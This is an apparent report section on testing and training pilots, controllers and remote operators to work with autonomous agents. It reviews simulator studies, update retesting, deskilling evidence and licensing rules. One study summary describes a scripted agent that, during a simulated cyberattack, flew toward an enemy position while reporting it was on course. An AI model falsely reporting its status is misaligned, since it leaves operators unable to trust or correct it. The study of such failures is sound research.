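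To test teamwork, examiners would have to assess a controller and an agent together. They could give each information the other needs and see whether they share it, or have the controller make a plausible mistake and see whether the pair corrects it. They should repeat the exercises with the controller working alone and with a human colleague, because a strong controller could otherwise make a poor agent look good. Alves and colleagues also consider giving machine crew members an initial knowledge check, followed by periodic checks like those for airline pilots.

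### Which pilots did the test include?

Each of these methods represents people crudely or not at all. In the formal model, a pilot can only agree, disagree or say nothing. A monitor may represent the pilot only by a response time, and Machine Basic Training has no human partner. An STPA analyst can consider many kinds of pilot, but the analysis leaves out any the analyst doesn't think of.

Real crews can also answer late, press the wrong button, or agree without reading the message. Agreement without reading is especially hard to test for, because the model records it as a correct response. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) draws on more detailed approaches, including models of workload and error, and statistical predictions of an operator's next action. These can produce more varied behavior, but engineers still have to show that it resembles that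 of the system's future users.

Simulator trials with real crews are the natural check, but they cannot show that a rare mistake is rare enough. If *n* crews all respond correctly, we can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 5% for 60 crews. In the earlier certification example, crews could respond wrongly to the fault only once in 10,000 times, and showing that would take about 30,000 crews with no failures.

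No manufacturer will run that many trials. A smaller number is still worthwhile if the crews differ in experience, training, language and fatigue, because the aim is then to discover how people fail. Engineers could learn more about this from sixty varied crews than from 600 test pilots. They can add each new kind of failure to the hazard analysis and the formal model, then change the design so that the failure no longer leads to an accident.

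### What to test again after an update

A new version of an agent can upset habits that pilots formed with the old one, so a manufacturer cannot assume that evidence about the team still applies. Repeating every test after every update would be safe but might discourage manufacturers from fixing faults. It is more practical to record which evidence depends on which assumption, and repeat the tests that a change affects:

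| What changes | What needs testing again |
|---|---|
| The wording of an alert | Whether crews understand it and respond in time |
| The error at which the machine warns the pilot | Proofs that use this limit, and crews' responses to earlier or later warnings |
| A retrained neural network | The full examination with new exercises, old cases that the previous version got right, and whether crews can predict its errors |
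| The number of aircraft one person supervises | The hazard analysis and every assumption about response time, even though the software is the same |

The Collins model keeps the requirements and assumptions for both pilot and machine in one place, so engineers can change a role in the model and see which proofs fail. The MIT method similarly links each hazard to the design decisions that address it. Engineers can't use either one to trace an assumption that nobody wrote down, for example that pilots will look at a display because they always have.

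When a copilot keeps learning after it enters service, its developers can avoid repeating some proofs by fixing limits on what it may learn and proving that the requirements hold for every value within them. The alert-learning copilot suits this approach because it always warns about dangerous errors. But the proof would not cover a pilot who starts a shift with a copilot that a colleague has trained to give fewer alerts. The pilot might take the lack of an alert to mean that the position is accurate. The airline could reset the copilot before each flight. It could instead store separate settings for each pilot, but it would then need to test what happens when two pilots with different settings share a cockpit.

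Some problems will appear only once a team is in service. Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new kinds of human-machine team gradually, starting with work such as fighting wildfires or delivering hurricane relief, where the people exposed to unknown risks also stand to gain a lot. They want operators to collect data that could reveal a problem before it causes an accident. That requires recording failures and also ordinary flights, including those in which a pilot corrected the machine and nothing else went wrong.

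## Training people to work with autonomous agents

Even if airlines introduce a new cockpit agent gradually, its first crews will need training before they fly with it. Pilots already learn to cross-check each other and to use scripted automation. With an agent, they would also have to learn its limits and learn to question it, notice when it has misunderstood them, and take over when little time remains.

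### What airline pilots practice now

Pilots who move to a new type of airliner study its systems and practice normal and emergency procedures in a simulator. They return to the simulator regularly to fly by hand and deal with failures, such as the loss of an engine. Pollitt and colleagues report that in 2015 regulators added resilience and handling startle and surprise to the compulsory syllabus for crew resource management (CRM).

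Competency-based training is organized around abilities that apply to many problems. Those listed by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) include applying procedures, flying by hand, using automation, communication, teamwork, situation awareness, workload management and problem-solving. An instructor grading how a crew handles an engine failure considers how they shared the work as well as whether they completed the checklist. In evidence-based training, airlines use flight data, incident reports and earlier training results to choose what pilots practice. If the records show many approaches that are too fast, pilots get more practice at flying approaches at the right speed.

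These methods prepare people to work with an agent better than a fixed list of maneuvers does, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. But the quality of the training varies. According to Pollitt and colleagues, regulators give airlines a long list of CRM topics with little guidance on content, and pilots with no expertise in designing training write many of the courses. If regulators add "artificial intelligence" to the list without guidance on what to teach, some airlines will probably cover it in only a few slides.

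### Knowing the agent's limits

A pilot could learn an agent's limits by reading about it or by working with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods in a study of 60 people, most of them regular video-game players. Each person flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside another controlled by an agent. They had to identify targets on a map and then identify the targets' weapons at a closer, more dangerous range.

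One group read a six-page description of the agent, another flew a practice round with it, and a control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four rounds and took a three-question quiz on what the agent would do.

| Preparation | Average score per round | Correct predictions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands only | 1,275 | 1.50 |
| Six-page description | 1,287 | 1.85 |
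| Practice round | 1,295 | 1.84 |

The scores were similar, and the differences in the quiz could easily be due to chance. But preparation changed how people used the agent. Its aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work, and both prepared groups did so sooner. Many of those who had read the description relied on the agent too much and gave it all the dangerous work. This protected their own aircraft, but they missed the bonus for finishing early. Those who had practiced were more willing to let the agent choose its own targets, though they understood less about how it did so.

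In one quiz question, people had to predict what the agent would do when one quarter of the map had six more unknown targets than the next. When the agent set its own priorities, it would favor a quarter only if the difference was at least seven. Fewer than half of each group answered correctly, and even people who had read the rules often couldn't apply them.

Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a description, structured practice and free exploration. They did not test the combination, but it would address the weaknesses they found in each method. To check what the pilot has learned, an examiner could pause a simulation and ask what the agent will do next and what would make it do something else. The cases should fall just inside and just outside the agent's limits, where a vague understanding is most likely to fail.

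### Questioning it and noticing a misunderstanding

Pilots need a mix of good and bad advice to practice questioning an agent. If an agent recommends ten diversions in a simulator and three are unsafe, a pilot who rejects all ten catches every unsafe one but also rejects seven good ones. The examiner therefore has to record both the bad advice a pilot accepts and the good advice the pilot rejects. The examiner also has to ask for the pilot's reasons, since a pilot can reject bad advice by luck.

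Crews need separate practice in noticing when an agent has misunderstood them. For example, an agent might take "we may need to divert" as an instruction to divert. Pilots and controllers already catch such errors by having the pilot repeat each clearance while the controller listens for mistakes. An agent could similarly restate the crew's goal before acting on it. In training, instructors could make some of these restatements wrong and measure how long pilots take to notice and whether their corrections work.

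In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested training for failures of this kind. They used the same drone task as the earlier experiment with a synthetic pilot. Each of the 30 teams had two participants, a navigator and a photographer, who thought a computer was flying the drone. A researcher in another room was actually playing the pilot from a script.

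Ten teams received basic training. Another ten practiced with a more communicative "agent", which waited 20 seconds instead of 60 before sending or requesting important information. Trainers told the last ten teams that the agent was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. The agent responded slowly during their practice mission.

All the teams then flew five 40-minute missions, with failures in the last four. Some failures affected equipment, as when the photographer's flight data disappeared. In others, the agent made errors, such as misunderstanding messages and setting the wrong speed and altitude until its teammates corrected it. In a simulated cyberattack, it flew toward an enemy position while reporting that it was on course.

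The researchers expected communication practice to help teams with equipment failures, and warnings about the agent to help them with its mistakes. Communication practice made no difference to how teams handled equipment failures, but teams that had it overcame more of the agent's failures than teams with basic training. They also photographed targets more efficiently and volunteered more information for each request they made. The warned teams did not perform better. When asked a single question about trust after the last mission, they reported trusting the agent more than the other teams did, but a longer questionnaire found no significant difference.

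Warnings may make a machine's failures less surprising without teaching anyone how to correct them. Communication practice is more promising, because its effects lasted after the agent returned to its usual slower script. But the study had only ten teams in each group and took place in one session of about seven hours, so it doesn't show whether the habits last for months, which an airline would need to know.

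### Taking over late

Most evidence on late takeovers comes from cars. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. An average would hide the slowest drivers, who are most at risk when time is short. A driver can also have both hands on the wheel before understanding the traffic situation.

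Pilots could practice with an agent that hands over control at unexpected moments, with varying amounts of warning and some actions unfinished. For example, it might hand over the throttles with the airbrakes still extended. The pilot would steady the aircraft, find out what the agent still controlled, and only then look for the cause of the handover. The examiner should time how long the pilot takes to steady the aircraft, rather than to touch the controls, and then ask the pilot who is controlling what.

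The timing of the agent's failures in training has to vary. If the agent always fails ten minutes into the session, pilots will learn to expect it. Pollitt and colleagues cite research in which crews who trained with varied, unpredictable scenarios performed better in unexpected events.

### Planned disruptions

Perturbation training applies the same idea to teamwork. Instructors disrupt the way team members usually coordinate, for example by closing a communication channel, so that the team has to find another way to do the job. In *Training adaptive teams* (2010), Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Polemnia Amazeen studied 26 all-human drone crews and compared perturbation training with training in fixed procedures and with cross-training, in which crew members learn each other's jobs.

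Each crew flew nine missions, three of which tested how well it adapted to something new. Perturbation-trained crews did significantly better than the others in two of the three tests. Cross-trained crews had the highest average in the other test and gained more shared knowledge of teamwork. Crews trained on procedures adapted least. Procedures are still necessary, but an airline that teaches pilots only the standard way to work with an agent may leave them poorly prepared for when that way fails.

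*Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* extends the method to a person and a robot that both learn. They practice several versions of a task, and the robot uses what it learned from the earlier versions to adapt to a new one. In experiments with 48 people, the teams performed well on new versions. This would be hard to do in an airliner because the proposed European rules exclude systems that keep learning in service, so the pilots would have to do all the adapting.

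### Swapping roles with a robot

Cross-training can also include a machine. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) had 36 people work with a robot on a simple job in which the person placed screws and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place all the screws first and others wanted the robot to drill each one immediately, so the person's plan and the robot's could easily clash.

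One group trained in a virtual workshop by swapping jobs with the robot. While the person placed screws, the robot updated its predictions of what the person would do next. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that the person will place the next screw without waiting, and gives this estimate the weight of four observations, two of each kind. If the person then does so three times in a row, the estimate becomes:

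(2 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 5/7, or about 71%

In one group, when the person and the robot swapped jobs, the robot raised the score of each drilling action the person chose, so it became more likely to drill the same way. People in the other group always placed the screws and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

After training, the robot's plan matched 96% of the drilling actions people wanted in the swapping group and 75% in the rating group. The swapping group also trusted the robot more. Everyone then did the job with a real robot. Nikolaidis and Shah compared how smoothly they worked using only the 20 people who liked to place one screw while the robot drilled another:

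| | Swapped jobs | Rated the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time person and robot moved at once | 5.44 seconds | 3.18 seconds |
| Time person waited | 7.19 seconds | 10.17 seconds |
| Time robot waited | 4.61 seconds | 9.22 seconds |

The paper reports 71% more simultaneous movement and 41% less waiting by the person. The first figure is right, but the averages give a reduction in waiting of only 29%. (The rating group waited 41% longer than the swapping group, which is a different comparison.)

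The experiment can't show how much the people learned, because swapping roles also gave the robot demonstrations to copy. An agent that no longer learns would not change after swapping roles with a pilot, but the pilot might still learn something useful by trying to choose a diversion airport with only the agent's data, for example, that the data include nothing about a sick passenger.

Training with a machine partner does not always make a measurable difference. *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (2024) found that the type of training had no significant effect on later results.

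### What pilots forget

While pilots supervise an agent, they do not practice the work themselves. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated approach by hand, without the usual automated guidance. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Lack of practice is the most likely explanation, although the study did not follow the same pilots over time.

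In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with hand flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument. Pilots who said their minds tended to wander while the automation was flying had more of these problems.

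These results matter more for agents than for autopilots, because an agent would take over much of the planning as well as the control. Besides extra hand-flying practice, pilots would need sessions in which they choose the route, manage the fuel and diagnose faults with the agent switched off.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

A 2025 study of endoscopists is the clearest sign so far that experts may get worse at a task after using AI for it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced an AI system to point out possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

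The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced. Afterward, in procedures without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). If AI caused the fall, endoscopists working without it would find no adenoma in about 60 more patients in every 1,000.

According to the review, a weakness of the study is that it did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or not. Different patients, the time of year or some other change could therefore explain part of the fall, and three months is a short period. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centers that had started with higher detection rates. Chance would also tend to produce this pattern, because an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three.

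Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Scientific American reports that the researchers think constant use of such tools can make clinicians less motivated and less focused. A doctor who still knows what an adenoma looks like might search less carefully after getting used to help. That problem calls for changes to the way people work, rather than the extra practice that would remedy lost skill.

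Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian one counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
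|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it. After they stopped, neither group was significantly better or worse than before, after adjustment for differences such as patients' age. This weakens the case for a large, general loss of skill, but it does not refute the Polish result. The Norwegian doctors stopped using AI completely and then did many procedures without it, so they had time to readjust, whereas the Polish doctors worked without AI during a period when their centers were also using it. An airline pilot who suddenly loses an agent in flight is in a position more like that of the Polish doctors.

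The order of training may matter for beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had first trained with AI later did better on quality measures. Six doctors are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to assume that early use of AI always prevents learning.

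### Proposals for airline training

*Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, July 2026) proposes adding human-AI skills to competency-based and evidence-based training. Pilots would practice with ambiguous AI behavior in scenarios with no clear right answer. Instructors would assess whether pilots notice the ambiguity, say so, manage their workload and act in time. This fits how instructors already grade crews, although they would need agreed examples of good and poor performance to grade consistently.

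Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, offer a more specific list for pilots who fly alone with an AI copilot:

| Ability | Proposed training |
|---|---|
| Understanding the AI's logic and limits | Simulators in which the AI explains itself |
| Relying on it appropriately | Scenarios in which it fails |
| Working without a human colleague | Practice under stress |
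| Communicating with it | Spoken-language drills |
| Judging responsibility under shared control | Discussion of ethical cases |

They also want pilots to learn "prompt engineering", which means wording requests so that the AI gives useful answers. They say structured requests improved task success by 64% in an earlier test. But that figure is the rise in average scores from 2.8 to 4.6, so it does not mean pilots completed 64% more tasks. Neither proposal reports a trial in which pilots took the training and then flew better with an agent.

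Regulators also lack a common set of human-AI competencies, according to Ziakkas and colleagues, which makes it hard to design courses or compare results. Two airlines could each certify that a pilot "manages AI well" and mean different things. A useful standard would specify the behavior, the conditions and the acceptable error. One such behavior is noticing that an agent has misstated the crew's goal before it acts on it. In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues are developing measures of how teams respond over time to machine and equipment failures. These measures could eventually help examiners grade a team's recovery as well as the final result.

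Regulators may have time to agree on a standard. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says that EASA does not expect to approve cooperative or collaborative AI before 2035. He advises schools to start with simpler assistants and basic AI literacy. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants people to keep all decision-making authority. Even under that rule, pilots would have to learn to question an AI's advice.

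### What controllers ask for

IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, has long held that working controllers should help design and introduce new systems, which would give them a say before training begins. Procter and Rouncefield's study suggests that controllers would also need to learn how an agent fails and handle enough live traffic to stay capable of taking over. But there is little direct evidence of what controllers would want after using an agent.

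Controllers may also reject the kind of advice they say they want. In simulator experiments by Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, 16 controllers received advice on how to keep aircraft apart. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution, and controllers rejected these replays about a quarter of the time. Controllers could practice comparing several safe solutions to learn to distinguish unsafe advice from safe advice that differs from what they would do at that moment.

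### Licensing remote operators

A remote operator needs some of the same abilities as a pilot with an agent, but usually has less information and may join a situation already in progress. The requirements differ widely:

| Work | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Flying small commercial drones in the US | A written test and regular refresher training, but no flight test |
| Flying large remotely piloted aircraft internationally | A remote pilot license, under ICAO standards that took effect in 2022 |
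| Driving a car remotely in Germany | A minimum age of 21, at least three years with a driving license, and special training |
| Supervising driverless vehicles in Germany | A technical qualification, a driving license and training from the manufacturer |
| Controlling a ship from shore | No international license specifically for remote operators |

The main international convention on seafarers' training applies to people who serve on board. The classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships, has published a competence standard for staff in remote control centers, but it does not replace a license. Experienced mariners are an obvious choice for these jobs, although they may miss cues they would get on board, such as the movement of the deck.

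Most of these requirements test whether someone can operate one vehicle. They test much less well whether a supervisor can divide attention among several vehicles, which is how companies hope to save money. An examiner could send the supervisor help requests from two vehicles at once, delay the video from one, and measure how long the supervisor takes to respond to the other. The supervisor should also have to join an unfamiliar situation and describe it correctly before giving an instruction.

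Regulators can license companies instead of individuals. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, for example, provides for licensing the companies that oversee vehicles with no driver. This makes sense when safety depends on staffing and shift patterns as much as on individual skill, but the regulator would then have to check how the company trains and tests its staff.

### Should training make up for design?

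Better machines might make much of this training unnecessary. Pechlivanis and colleagues conclude that human-AI teaming is a design problem, which fits poorly with their call for prompt engineering. If a pilot in an emergency has to remember the right way to word a question, the designers should probably make the machine better at understanding ordinary questions or give the pilot a button. The manufacturer can often fix the problem once, instead of airlines having to train every pilot and repeat the training as pilots forget it.

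The autothrottle on Asiana 214, for example, usually protected against low speed but did not do so in HOLD mode. Pilots could have learned this exception, but removing it would have been safer because they would not have had to remember it.

A machine can be well designed and still require a lot of training for the people who use it. Pilots spend years learning to work with other people, and an agent that can plan a diversion gives them more to learn about than an autopilot that holds an altitude. They need to know what the agent is good at, when to give it work and how to disagree with it. Better screens can make this easier to learn but cannot replace practice.

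Trying to minimize training can make a design worse. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the 737 MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Because the manual left out MCAS, pilots could complete the short course without learning about it. A regulator who treated little training as proof of good design would reward manufacturers for cutting training in this way.

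What pilots have to learn is a better guide to whether a machine needs improvement than how long they take to learn it. Practicing joint decisions may be worthwhile, but a long list of exceptions to memorize suggests that the machine needs improvement. Designers and trainers have to work together early to tell the difference. Anania, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations*, note that the US military has often developed unmanned systems before it fully understood how it would use them. They argue for developing the training alongside the machine, because the right training depends on design choices such as how much the machine does by itself.

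Early training sessions can also test the machine's design. If crews with different backgrounds keep making the same mistake after good instruction, the manufacturer should change the machine. If the crews stop making it, the manufacturer still has to retest them months later before relying on their response in a safety assessment. Bowers, Johnson, Nikolaidis and their colleagues measured the effects of training soon after it ended, but airline pilots may have to remember a lesson for six months before they need it.
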